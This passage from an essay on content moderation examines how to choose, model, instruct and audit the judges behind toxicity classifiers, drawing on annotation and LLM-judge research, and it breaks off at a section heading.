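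The agreement may be weaker in practice, because Solomon's participants read descriptions of posts and never had to decide whether a particular sentence was dehumanising, which raters often argue about. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed mock posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans. Severity again mattered most, but people also favoured their own ideological camp. The difference in thresholds is even larger for misinformation. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found that Republicans who accepted that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed.

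The choice of judges matters less for extreme posts. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026), 13,475 people in ten countries read a post calling its targets "filthy animals" who should be punished. Nearly three-quarters wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and whether the post attacked people over ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation made little difference. In every country, people who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were more likely to want removal or suspension. This strengthens the case for a quota based on judges' views about free expression.

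### Arguments for extra seats

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives two reasons to listen especially to the people a post targets: they have the most at stake, and they probably know most about the harm. The first reason is about fairness and would apply even if outsiders understood the post equally well. The second treats group members' judgements as evidence, in Coyne's sense, and is weaker when members disagree or the post has nothing to do with their group.

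Another reason is that a group with 6% of the seats may lose nearly every vote in which its standards differ from the majority's, whereas people who lose a vote can usually hope to win a later one. Proportional seats give the group's members an equal say in each decision but very little influence over the results.

Fleisig's team propose a way to give members more say only where these reasons apply. Their software predicts which group a post targets, then predicts how raters from that group would score it. Its error in predicting those raters' average scores was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored who the raters were. LGB raters would have extra influence over a post about gay people but no extra influence over a quarrel about football. The method resembles the conditional juries in jury learning, except that no operator picks the jurors.

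### Arguments against extra seats

When a classifier removes content for everyone, people outside the favoured group can object that their votes count for less. A pool of judges that was 40% LGB, for example, would represent LGB people at almost seven times their share of the population.

It may also be impossible to satisfy every group. If the majority-vote thresholds are taken literally, a pool would need to be 70% LGB and 60% Black. Those figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the moderators would have to be both. Chen and Lee varied one trait at a time and didn't test such a pool. Muslims, Jews, disabled people and others could make similar claims. Somebody would have to decide which claims to accept, because a lottery with quotas only enforces the shares the organisers choose.

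Giving a group more seats also gives its members more work. If LGB people are 6% of users and do 40% of the reviewing, each of them reviews, on average, about ten times as many comments as anyone else. Much of this material is abuse. The *ModelCitizens* team gave its raters content warnings and a guide to mental health resources because of the risk of harm.

These objections are strongest against a fixed bonus on every comment. They are weaker against giving a group extra seats on posts about that group, because its members have a particular stake and relevant knowledge, and their votes may save harmless posts as well as remove hateful ones. Even then, a platform should choose several members with different views, and it needs some evidence that the group judges such posts differently from outsiders.

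### Private filters and shared removal

With private filters, groups don't have to compete for seats on the same panel. LGB users can follow a panel made up entirely of LGB people, and nobody else loses a comment they wanted to read. Users who dislike that panel's view of reclaimed slurs can follow a different panel.

Letting users choose works only if there are separate panels to choose from. Chen and Lee repeated their simulations using what raters said they personally would want to see, and got similar results. So if everyone's private filter relied on a single mixed pool of raters, it would leave much the same gaps as shared removal. Since most people keep the default, the make-up of the default panel still matters.

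Simple word filters don't solve the problem either. Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to a filter setting for the n-word because it would also hide the word when Black users reclaim it. Choosing a panel of people who understand that use would be better than blocking the word, but the panel would still have to guess who wrote each post.

When a classifier removes posts for everyone, any change to the seats on its panel affects what other people can say and read. Such a change needs a stronger justification than a user's preference, so giving a group extra seats only for posts about that group is easier to defend than giving it extra seats for every post. A platform could use a representative panel for most posts, add members of the targeted group for posts about them, and leave milder disagreements to private filters.

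## Whether a model can speak for the chosen judges

Adding members of a targeted group to a panel protects the group only if their judgement is applied to each post. On a site with 100,000 new comments a day, a jury of twelve would have to give 1.2 million ratings, so in practice a model has to predict what the chosen judges would say. It can learn from the labels each judge has already given, infer ratings from the judge's demographic traits, or be prompted to answer as a certain kind of person. Past labels have worked much better than traits or role-play.

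### Learning from each rater's past labels

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review more than 110 works on modelling disagreement between raters. The oldest models assume that every item has one true label and treat raters who depart from it as unreliable, so they don't help an operator who wants dissenters' judgements. Later models give each rater a separate output, which is hard to do when there are thousands of raters and each has labelled only a few items. Jury learning belongs to a newer family that represents raters by embeddings, so one person's labels can help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens conclude that this partial pooling works best.

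*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that tested how well systems could predict the labels that particular people gave to new texts. The organisers compared each team's system with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Raters | Training labels per rater | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
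| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 120 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| How sarcastic is this response? | 872 | 29 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Do these questions mean the same? | 4 | 400 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Does this sentence follow from that one? | 4 | 361 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

(For irony and the last task, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the other two, it is the average miss as a share of the rating scale.)

The low errors on the last two tasks are a poor guide to moderation, because those tasks involved four raters who had each labelled hundreds of items and explained their answers. On the irony task, only one team did significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 29% of the labels wrong.

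Some of that error comes from the raters' own inconsistency. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean raters depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time, so a model that correctly predicted every rater's usual answer would still get about 15% of the labels wrong.

The overall winner was a language model whose prompt included the rater's earlier labels, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Cutting the earlier labels to one raised the sarcasm error from 0.156 to 0.185. Removing the rater's demographic details instead left the sarcasm error unchanged and raised the irony error only from 0.289 to 0.295.

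### Predicting from demographic traits

Orlikowski and others found in 2023 that demographic traits added nothing to a model that was already told which rater it was predicting. They pointed to the ecological fallacy, which Gordon's team had also warned about. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 2,614 raters and five tasks, including rating offensiveness. They trained a language model on the text alone, then added either each rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the rater, or both.

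When the training data included the same raters, traits improved the model's predictions, but rater IDs improved them much more, and adding traits to the IDs gave no substantial further improvement. The jury-learning experiments lacked this comparison. When the raters were new, traits barely helped.

Traits seem to have helped the model by identifying individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, the model can learn her rating habits from that description without learning anything about other women like her. Traits helped most with raters whose combination of traits was unique, and did little for those with a common combination.

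Fleisig's team, using a different model and dataset, found instead that traits were more useful than IDs. But Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used some of Kumar's toxicity ratings and also found that traits add little. They held back half of the raters from training, then gave the model different kinds of information about them. Past ratings were the most useful, followed by "value profiles", short descriptions of what a rater seems to care about, which another language model wrote from those ratings. The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics made a clear difference only in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong clue.

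Groups can still differ in their average judgements. Chen and Lee estimate that women are three percentage points more likely than men to want a given comment removed. That difference can add up over thousands of comments, but it is almost useless for predicting one woman's answer. Operators can still use traits to decide whom to recruit, but they then need labels from those recruits.

### Asking a language model to play a rater

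Persona prompting needs no labels, because the operator tells a language model to rate a comment as, say, a Black woman would. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 paper by Hu and Collier, who found that persona traits explained only a small fraction of the variation in people's answers. A persona might still move the model's ratings in the right direction.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the spread of ratings predicted by each of 23 open-weight models with the real spread among raters from the group. Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. On offensiveness, asking the instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests, as chatbots are) to answer as a Black rater made them match Black raters less well. Similarity fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about 30% of the predicted ratings one point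 further from the real ones. It fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and by 0.087 for Black women.

The personas raised the models' scores by more than the groups' own ratings exceeded the average. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 above the overall average, but the Black persona raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women scored comments only 0.003 above the average, but the female persona raised the models' scores by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that Black people and women take more offence.

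The persona moved versions of the models without instruction tuning closer to every group on average, though partly because it happened to correct errors they made about everyone. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the best current systems may do better, but within that range larger models were no easier to steer. An operator without labels from a group shouldn't expect a prompt to supply that group's views.

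### Errors that the jurors share

Averaging twelve mediocre predictions can give a good one, provided that the errors cancel out. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one juror's error and ρ the correlation between two jurors' errors. The typical error of an average over *n* jurors is then

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

With 12 jurors and σ = 0.8, the average is off by about 0.23 if the errors are independent and about 0.48 if they correlate at 0.3. At that correlation, even a thousand jurors would only reduce the error to 0.44.

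Suppose a real jury would give a comment an average score of 1.3, and any average above 1 counts as toxic. If the errors in predicting individual jurors' scores follow a bell curve, the modelled jury will wrongly classify the comment as non-toxic about 10% of the time when those errors are independent, and 27% of the time when their correlation is 0.3.

Modelled jurors are likely to share errors because the same software predicts all their judgements. If it fails to detect a joke, the error affects its predictions for every juror, and drawing more juries does not correct it.

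Even separate language models can share so many errors that combining their judgements barely improves accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors (ρ) was 0.39. By the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of models, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time.

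Varying the prompts doesn't make models' errors much more independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

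Those panels consisted of different models answering the same question, while a modelled jury is one model predicting different people. Gordon and colleagues reported an average error of 0.61 for individual modelled jurors and 0.27 for juries of ten, where independent errors would have given about 0.19. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 between jurors' errors, which would make twelve jurors worth between five and six independent ones. This estimate is crude, since the two figures come from different sets of comments. It also describes whoever happened to rate each comment, and a jury drawn mainly from a group the model misunderstands could do much worse.

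### How many labels a new user needs

Someone who wants a filter based on their own judgement usually isn't in the training data. The easiest thing to learn about them is how strict they are. Suppose a person's ratings vary by about 1 point around their usual level, and usual levels vary by about 0.5 points between people. As an estimate of the person's usual level, the average of their own *n* labels has an expected squared error of 1/*n*, and the group's average has an expected squared error of 0.25, so the personal average is better after more than four labels.

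With partial pooling, the model can shift gradually towards the personal average as labels accumulate. In this example, after *n* labels it would give the personal average a weight of *n* / (*n* + 4), which is 0.5 after four labels and 0.83 after twenty. Learning which subjects bother someone takes longer, because each label covers only a few of them.

In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) simulated new users by taking 100 people who had each labelled 10 to 25 comments. They built a profile from 2 to 22 of each person's labels and used it to predict the rest. Even a profile built from two labels predicted better than an average of all 100 profiles.

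But the averaged profile was a weak baseline. It scored 61.8% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrongly flagged posts, while the full personalised system scored 81.5%. In other researchers' tests on the same dataset, an ordinary classifier with no personal information scored 80.5%. Those tests used a different set-up, so the comparison is loose, but personalisation may add little to a good general classifier. The personalised system also made a serious kind of mistake, since about 29% of the posts it flagged were ones the user considered neutral.

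Gajewska's team treat a profile as fully reliable only after 100 labels, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used hundreds per rater to train models of individuals. Few users will label that many examples. An operator could instead sort people into types. Sorensen and colleagues found that two types captured 60% of the useful information about raters in a dataset on chatbot safety, but types were much less informative for Kumar's ratings. A sensible design would start new users on a group average, ask them for around twenty labels and keep adjusting from there.

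### New slang and changing standards

Kumar's raters gave their answers by 2021. A jury modelled on them will keep applying the standards they had then, even if the raters have since changed their minds. Researchers have hardly measured how quickly such models go out of date.

Gajewska's system adjusts to users who keep giving feedback. Once a profile is well established, each label that conflicts with a threshold moves that threshold 10% of the way towards the new post's severity. After 22 such moves, the threshold's original value has only a tenth of the weight in its current value. This adjustment doesn't help with raters who did one paid task and left, because they give no further feedback.

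An operator could check whether raters' standards have changed by asking the same raters to label old posts again. Some answers will differ just because people are inconsistent, so the operator needs to compare the original labels with new ones after a week and after a year. If 25% of answers differ after a week and 35% after a year, the extra ten points suggest that standards have changed.

A model can also be wrong about new content, even if nobody has changed their mind. When a new slur appears, the software has no labels for it and may predict that every juror will find it harmless. All 100 juries would then agree, and the operator would mistake the case for a clear one. Low predicted disagreement therefore isn't a safe reason to skip asking real jurors. Operators should ask them again when unfamiliar terms start to spread or when moderators repeatedly overrule the modelled jury. They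 should also regularly send jurors a random sample of posts, including ones the software considers easy.

### The averaged classifier misrepresents people too

Defenders of modelled juries can reply that ordinary classifiers also mispredict people's judgements, as Gordon's tests showed. They can add that these errors are harder to see, because nobody can check a verdict against the views of unnamed raters.

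This is a good reply to anyone who would reject modelled jurors in favour of a single averaged score. It doesn't justify persona prompting, since Occhipinti's team found that naming a minority group could give a worse match than naming no group. A site that tells a user "eight of twelve jurors, including four Black women, found this toxic" also attributes an opinion to people who never saw the comment, so it needs better evidence that the prediction is right than a site that uses an averaged classifier.

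### Testing a modelled panel against a real one

Statisticians have developed tests of whether a model can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each rater in turn and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out datasets like Kumar's.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, typically three, swaps one for the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used in the study of reclaimed slurs. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall to 0.34. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of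 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

The test compares the model with a typical rater from the whole pool, so a model that passes could still misjudge a small group chosen as the panel. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group. They also recommend it only where alpha is at least 0.2. Even the highest agreement on reclaimed slurs barely reached that level, so the test may be unsuitable for some of the posts where the choice of judges matters most.

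A more direct check would be to recruit two real panels with the composition the operator wants and have both judge the same new posts. Their rate of disagreement shows how much the verdict depends on which people were recruited. The operator then compares the modelled panel with one of the real ones. If the real panels differ on 15% of posts and the modelled panel differs from a real one on 17%, it does almost as well as another group of people would, whereas a difference of 30% would mean it does much worse.

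With 250 posts, the operator could estimate a disagreement rate of about 20% to within five percentage points. Two panels of twelve would need to give 6,000 ratings, far fewer than the half a million in Kumar's dataset. The posts should be recent and include plenty of borderline cases. The operator also needs a separate sample of similar size for posts about each group the panel is meant to protect, because a good overall result can hide a bad one for a small group.

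The acceptable gap depends on the use, and the operator should set it before seeing the results. A gap of several points could be acceptable for a private filter that users can switch off. For removing content for all users, the gap should be close to zero. If the model can't achieve that, it can still pick out the cases that real people should decide, as Venire does.

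## What the chosen judges should be told to do

A modelled panel reproduces its judges' answers to the operator's question, so the wording of that question affects every verdict. Operators can ask raters for their own view of a post (a descriptive instruction), as Kumar's team did, or tell them to apply a written rule regardless of their own view (a prescriptive instruction). Large platforms mostly give their moderators rules, and Facebook's ran to 300 pages in a version a whistleblower shared in 2021.

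### Sixty raters and three instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) proposed these two terms and tested how much the instruction matters. The study randomly assigned 60 raters in the UK to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were hard cases on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

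| What the raters had to answer | Average agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

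kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Judging by the figures, the raters who gave their own view chose the more common of the two answers about four times out of five. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 67% of the time, so agreement of 74% gives a kappa of only 0.20.

Raters given the detailed guidelines agreed almost unanimously on posts that people had argued about before. The short definition, which described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, made no measurable difference. Röttger and colleagues think raters who had only this definition fell back on their own views. An operator who writes a one-sentence rule may therefore believe the panel is applying it when the members are giving their own opinions.

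The experiment tested only one set of guidelines. It measured agreement, not whether the verdicts were right, and twenty people can agree because they are all applying the same bad rule.

### Choosing the raters or choosing the rule-writer

In the earlier example with seven raters in group A and three in group B, the verdict on a comment depended on group B's share of the vote, *w*. Now suppose the raters have a detailed rule that forbids the comment, and everyone applies it correctly except one person in group A. The score is

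(1 − *w*) × 6/7 + *w* × 3/3,

which is at least 0.86 whatever *w* is. If the author of the rule had instead made an exception for such comments, and one person in group A missed it, the score would be (1 − *w*) × 1/7, which never exceeds 0.14. The balance between the groups no longer affects the verdict, and the author of the rule decides it.

Röttger's results fit this. Each group had ten men and ten women, and pairs of raters given the detailed guidelines disagreed 6.3% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been between a man and a woman, men and women would still have agreed with each other 88% of the time, so swapping some men for women would have changed few verdicts.

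Users can therefore choose the raters, the rule-writers or both. An operator who composes a jury from Kumar's raters chooses only the raters, while a Reddit community that writes rules for a language model chooses the rule-writers. A Bluesky user who subscribes to a labeler accepts both its definitions and the way it applies them.

Asking judges for their opinions suits a private filter, because the user wants judges with similar tastes and doesn't need them to justify their verdicts. A written rule is more useful when a verdict removes a post for everyone, because people can read the rule before they post and challenge it afterwards. The operator can also learn more when judges disagree about a rule, since the disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that it has a gap. When judges give opinions, the operator can't tell a mistake from a sincere minority view.

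But whoever writes the rule can ignore minority views too, and no rule covers every post. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, suggest deciding part by part where judges should have discretion. They list five things that a definition of hate speech should either settle or deliberately leave open:

- which groups count as targets
- whether attacks on a socially dominant group count
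- whether it matters who is speaking
- how the post has to refer to the group
- what harm could follow

On their account, "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it is hate speech only if something, such as a slur, links it to the person's group. An operator could fix the list of groups and let the panel decide whether a joke is demeaning. The choice of panel would then mainly affect how jokes are classified.

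### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

A platform could avoid asking for judgements by having raters say only whether a post contains obscene language, for example, and having software apply the rule that obscene posts are violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this gives harsher verdicts than asking people whether the post breaks the rule.

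The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people looked at each of 2,000 images or comments and said which features were present, without seeing the code. Another 20 saw the code, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. If someone in the first group ticked any of the three features, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the item broke the code.

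The factual group produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The counting method could explain part of this gap. If people wrongly tick each of a code's three features 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the harmless items will have at least one tick. But the factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Telling the factual group what the labels were for, such as keeping comments "respectful", didn't remove the difference.

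Balagopalan's team suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are accusing someone. Wrongly deciding that someone's skirt broke the dress code could get an innocent person into trouble, while merely misjudging its length would not.

Classifiers trained on the factual labels were harsher too. When the researchers tested them against people's direct verdicts, these classifiers wrongly reported more violations than classifiers trained on such verdicts. On average, they lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been scrambled. The effect was less certain for comments, the case closest to moderation, because only 3.5% of individual comments got significantly different labels from the two groups and the models' accuracy varied a lot between training runs.

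Balagopalan's team found the largest gap for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a protected group is unlikely to have played much part. They offer this in reply to the objection that factual verdicts are better because they leave less room for prejudice. A platform may still prefer strict verdicts, but it should choose them openly rather than get them by accident from how it worded a question.

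### Why labels don't transfer between uses

The same problem arises whenever a classifier is used to decide a different question from the one its raters answered. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of using Perspective to enforce rules against toxic comments. Chen and Lee's results suggest that a site that removes whatever women rate as toxic would probably take down less than women want, while one that does the same with LGB raters' scores could take down more than they want.

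Labels gathered under a strict rule are equally unsuitable for modelling individual jurors. The raters' labels would all look alike, so an operator who gave six seats to women would get the rule-writer's opinion six times instead of the women's own opinions.

(Balagopalan's team call their factual labels "descriptive", which isn't what Röttger's team mean by the word. They would class both of Röttger's instructions as factual, because even the raters with detailed guidelines said whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's policy.)

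### A rule written by a thousand people

If the rule-writer has so much power, users may want to share the job. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write the principles for a chatbot. They used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between answers according to a written set of principles, the constitution. Participants voted on short statements and added their own on a website called Polis. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones.

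Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the proportions who agreed in each group:

consensus = Pr(agree | group A) × Pr(agree | group B).

Group A had 708 people and group B had 386. If everyone in A and 65% of B agree with a statement, it has 88% support overall but a consensus of only 0.65. A statement that 86% of each group accepts has slightly less support overall but a consensus of 0.74. The threshold was about 0.72, so only the second statement would get in.

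This partly answers *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The larger group couldn't impose a principle that the smaller one rejected. But a minority spread evenly across both groups could still be outvoted, as with bridging on Community Notes.

The researchers also made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting and set the threshold so that the result would contain as many ideas as the constitution that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was already using. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. The final document had 75 principles and shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's constitution, according to Anthropic (2023). It put more weight than Anthropic's did on impartiality and on access for disabled people.

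A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at maths and language. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model obeyed its constitution, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

That last gap would be more serious in moderation. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI shouldn't say racist things, but a principle that broad resembles the short definition that made no difference in Röttger's experiment. To control a classifier's verdicts, the public would also have to vote on details and hard cases, such as reclaimed slurs, where agreement would be harder to reach. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a possible way to get more specific principles, by drawing them from people's general values and their reasons for preferring one answer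 to another. People preferred the resulting constitution to one that software had inferred from preferences without those reasons.

### Classifiers that read the rule

A community can give its rules to a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, but the classifier may still apply them wrongly. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the model got every policy right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says the larger version did so on 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. This is a strict test, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47% if its errors were independent. In a more recent test, the model presented in *AdaGuard* (2026) named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of examples.

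A classifier can also produce the right verdict without following the policy, because it learned its own idea of harmful content in training. Zentropi tried to prevent this by training CoPE on policies that contradict each other, so that memorising any one standard would be useless. Dave Willner, a co-founder of Zentropi and so not an independent source, writes in Tech Policy Press that even leading models tend to follow their own safety training, while CoPE reads the text without strong preconceptions. He concedes that the method works only for categories on which people can reasonably agree, and that a policy like "this feels creepy" may be too vague for a machine.

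*LPG* (2026) describes a check in which researchers took posts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict. The verdict should have been "safe", since no remaining rule prohibited the posts. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built specifically to follow custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. An operator could run the same check on any classifier before using it to apply a community's rules.

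The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard displays can't replace such a check. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply.

### Rules compared with examples

An operator could show the model past decisions and let it work out the standard, instead of writing a policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves.

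The rules gave each model up to 3,014 words of policy, while the examples gave it one-sentence definitions with ten typical posts for each label. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with the examples, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Fewer than 30 of those posts were harmful, so Gemini's two scores are effectively the same. The examples made Gemini nearly three times as expensive to run, and made Gemma 4, an open-weight model, more than six times slower.

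Detail helped here, as it had with Röttger's raters. Models given only the one-sentence definitions flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. But Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar's team wrote substitutes with the help of another language model, based on documentation from Hive, the company whose software Bluesky uses to screen images. The team also didn't test the full rules and the examples together, although good guidelines for people usually contain both.

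Specialised safety models were hard to redirect to a new policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.24 on the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44.

### Two readings of one policy

Majumdar's team also compared how Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 applied the same full policy. The two usually chose the same label, but their disagreements were systematic. Gemma labelled a crude post about Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christian feeling, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of the language. Qwen also passed many posts that Gemma labelled rude. In those cases Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions for crude language that doesn't attack anyone.

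Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.27, compared with 0.81 when they originally labelled posts. On posts that one model classified as rude and the other as safe, the two researchers agreed about the better decision only 40% of the time.

Even with 177 written rules, then, choosing a model partly means choosing a judge. An operator can find out how much the choice matters by running two models on the same posts and reading the cases where they differ. If the community knows what it wants in those cases, it can add a rule. If its members disagree as much as the researchers did, the chosen panel should decide those cases.

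### A sample instruction sheet

Suppose a parents' forum has chosen a panel whose labels will train a classifier, and the classifier will remove comments for everyone. Its instructions might look like this:

| Part | What the panel reads |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this comment break the rule below? Answer yes, no or can't tell. Whether you would enjoy reading it doesn't matter. |
| Scope | Read the comment with the post it replies to. This rule covers attacks on people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Ignore ordinary rudeness, spam and false claims. |
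| Standard | A comment breaks the rule if it threatens or demeans people because they belong to one of these groups. Criticising a belief is allowed. So is quoting a slur to object to it, or using one about your own group. If you have to decide whether a joke is demeaning, use your own judgement as a member of this forum. |
| When to abstain | Choose "can't tell" if you don't understand the language or a reference, or if the answer depends on something you can't see, such as who the writer is. Don't choose it just because the case is close. |
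| Reasons | After answering yes, mark the words that break the rule and select the part they break. After answering no, select an exception if one applies. |

Judges are asked about a violation because the classifier will act on violations. They give their reasons afterwards, as Balagopalan's participants did, though the order made no significant difference in a follow-up test. Having judges mark words and select from a list also makes it harder for them to write "Decide" every time, as many of Weibo's jurors did. A real sheet would need several worked examples under the standard, including some that almost break the rule.

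The forum should decide how to count abstentions before it sees any results. If four of twelve judges say a comment should be removed, three say it shouldn't and five can't tell, removal has the support of 57% of those who answered but only 33% of the panel. It is better to send a comment with that many abstentions to people who know the missing context than to train the classifier on it.

A trial on about 50 comments would show whether the instruction sheet works. If the judges disagree about who is covered, the scope needs rewriting. The forum chose to leave jokes to the panel, so disagreement about them is expected, and the operator should keep each judge's answer instead of merging the answers.

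For a private filter, the forum would instead ask the judges "Would you want to see this comment?" and give them no standard to apply, because the user is choosing them for their own taste. The forum should store these answers separately so that nobody later uses them to decide what everyone else may read.

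## Auditing the judges and answering for the verdict

The parents' forum still has to find out whether its panel and classifier work as intended. Raters may lie about who they are or click without reading, and the model may predict their answers badly. Even with honest raters and accurate predictions, the verdicts may silence one group or leave another exposed to abuse. An operator has to check the raters, the model and the outcomes separately, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

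### Checking who the raters are

Quotas give raters a reason to lie about their traits, as they do in lotteries. But no document proves that someone is gay, and demanding proof would drive away many of the people the panel needs.

An organisation that already knows the rater could vouch for them instead. Bluesky's transparency report (2026) describes a similar arrangement for verifying accounts, in which news organisations vouch for their journalists and universities for their staff. A community group could confirm that a juror belongs in a seat without sharing anything else about them. The group would also gain some control over who gets seats, so a panel should let several groups vouch for jurors.

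### Why agreement with the majority is a bad test

The easiest way to check that raters take care is to compare their answers with the final result. X has done this on Community Notes since September 2022, when it introduced a score called Rating Impact. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

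Careless raters will often disagree with the final result, but so will careful raters with minority views. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and found signs that minority raters had started to follow the majority. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their position fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the trend among other raters.

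The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to the score, because in October 2022 Twitter started showing notes to all its US users and Elon Musk bought the company. People who had joined before the change did move further towards the majority than newcomers, but the difference was small.

The weaker correlation is also ambiguous. Bertani's team found that the two camps became less distinct after X switched to bridging, and interpreted this as a fall in polarisation. But raters would look less partisan whether they judged notes on their merits or copied the majority. Raters' retreat from controversial notes is better evidence of conformity, since a fair-minded rater has no reason to avoid them.

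Alimohammadi's team also built a model of how the penalty would work. A rater weighs their own view against the result they expect, and reports

rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected result,

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a heavier penalty means a lower ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and everyone expects a note to end up at 0.9. A majority rater who privately gives it 0.8 will report 0.84. A minority rater who privately gives it 0.2 will report 0.48. The same penalty shifts the minority rater's answer by 0.28 and the majority rater's by only 0.04.

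X's software would then place the minority rater closer to the centre than they are, or even in the other camp. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the estimated quality of some notes stays wrong however many ratings X collects. They also assumed that people conform more on controversial notes, which is plausible but can't be proved from the model.

### Scoring raters by their own consistency

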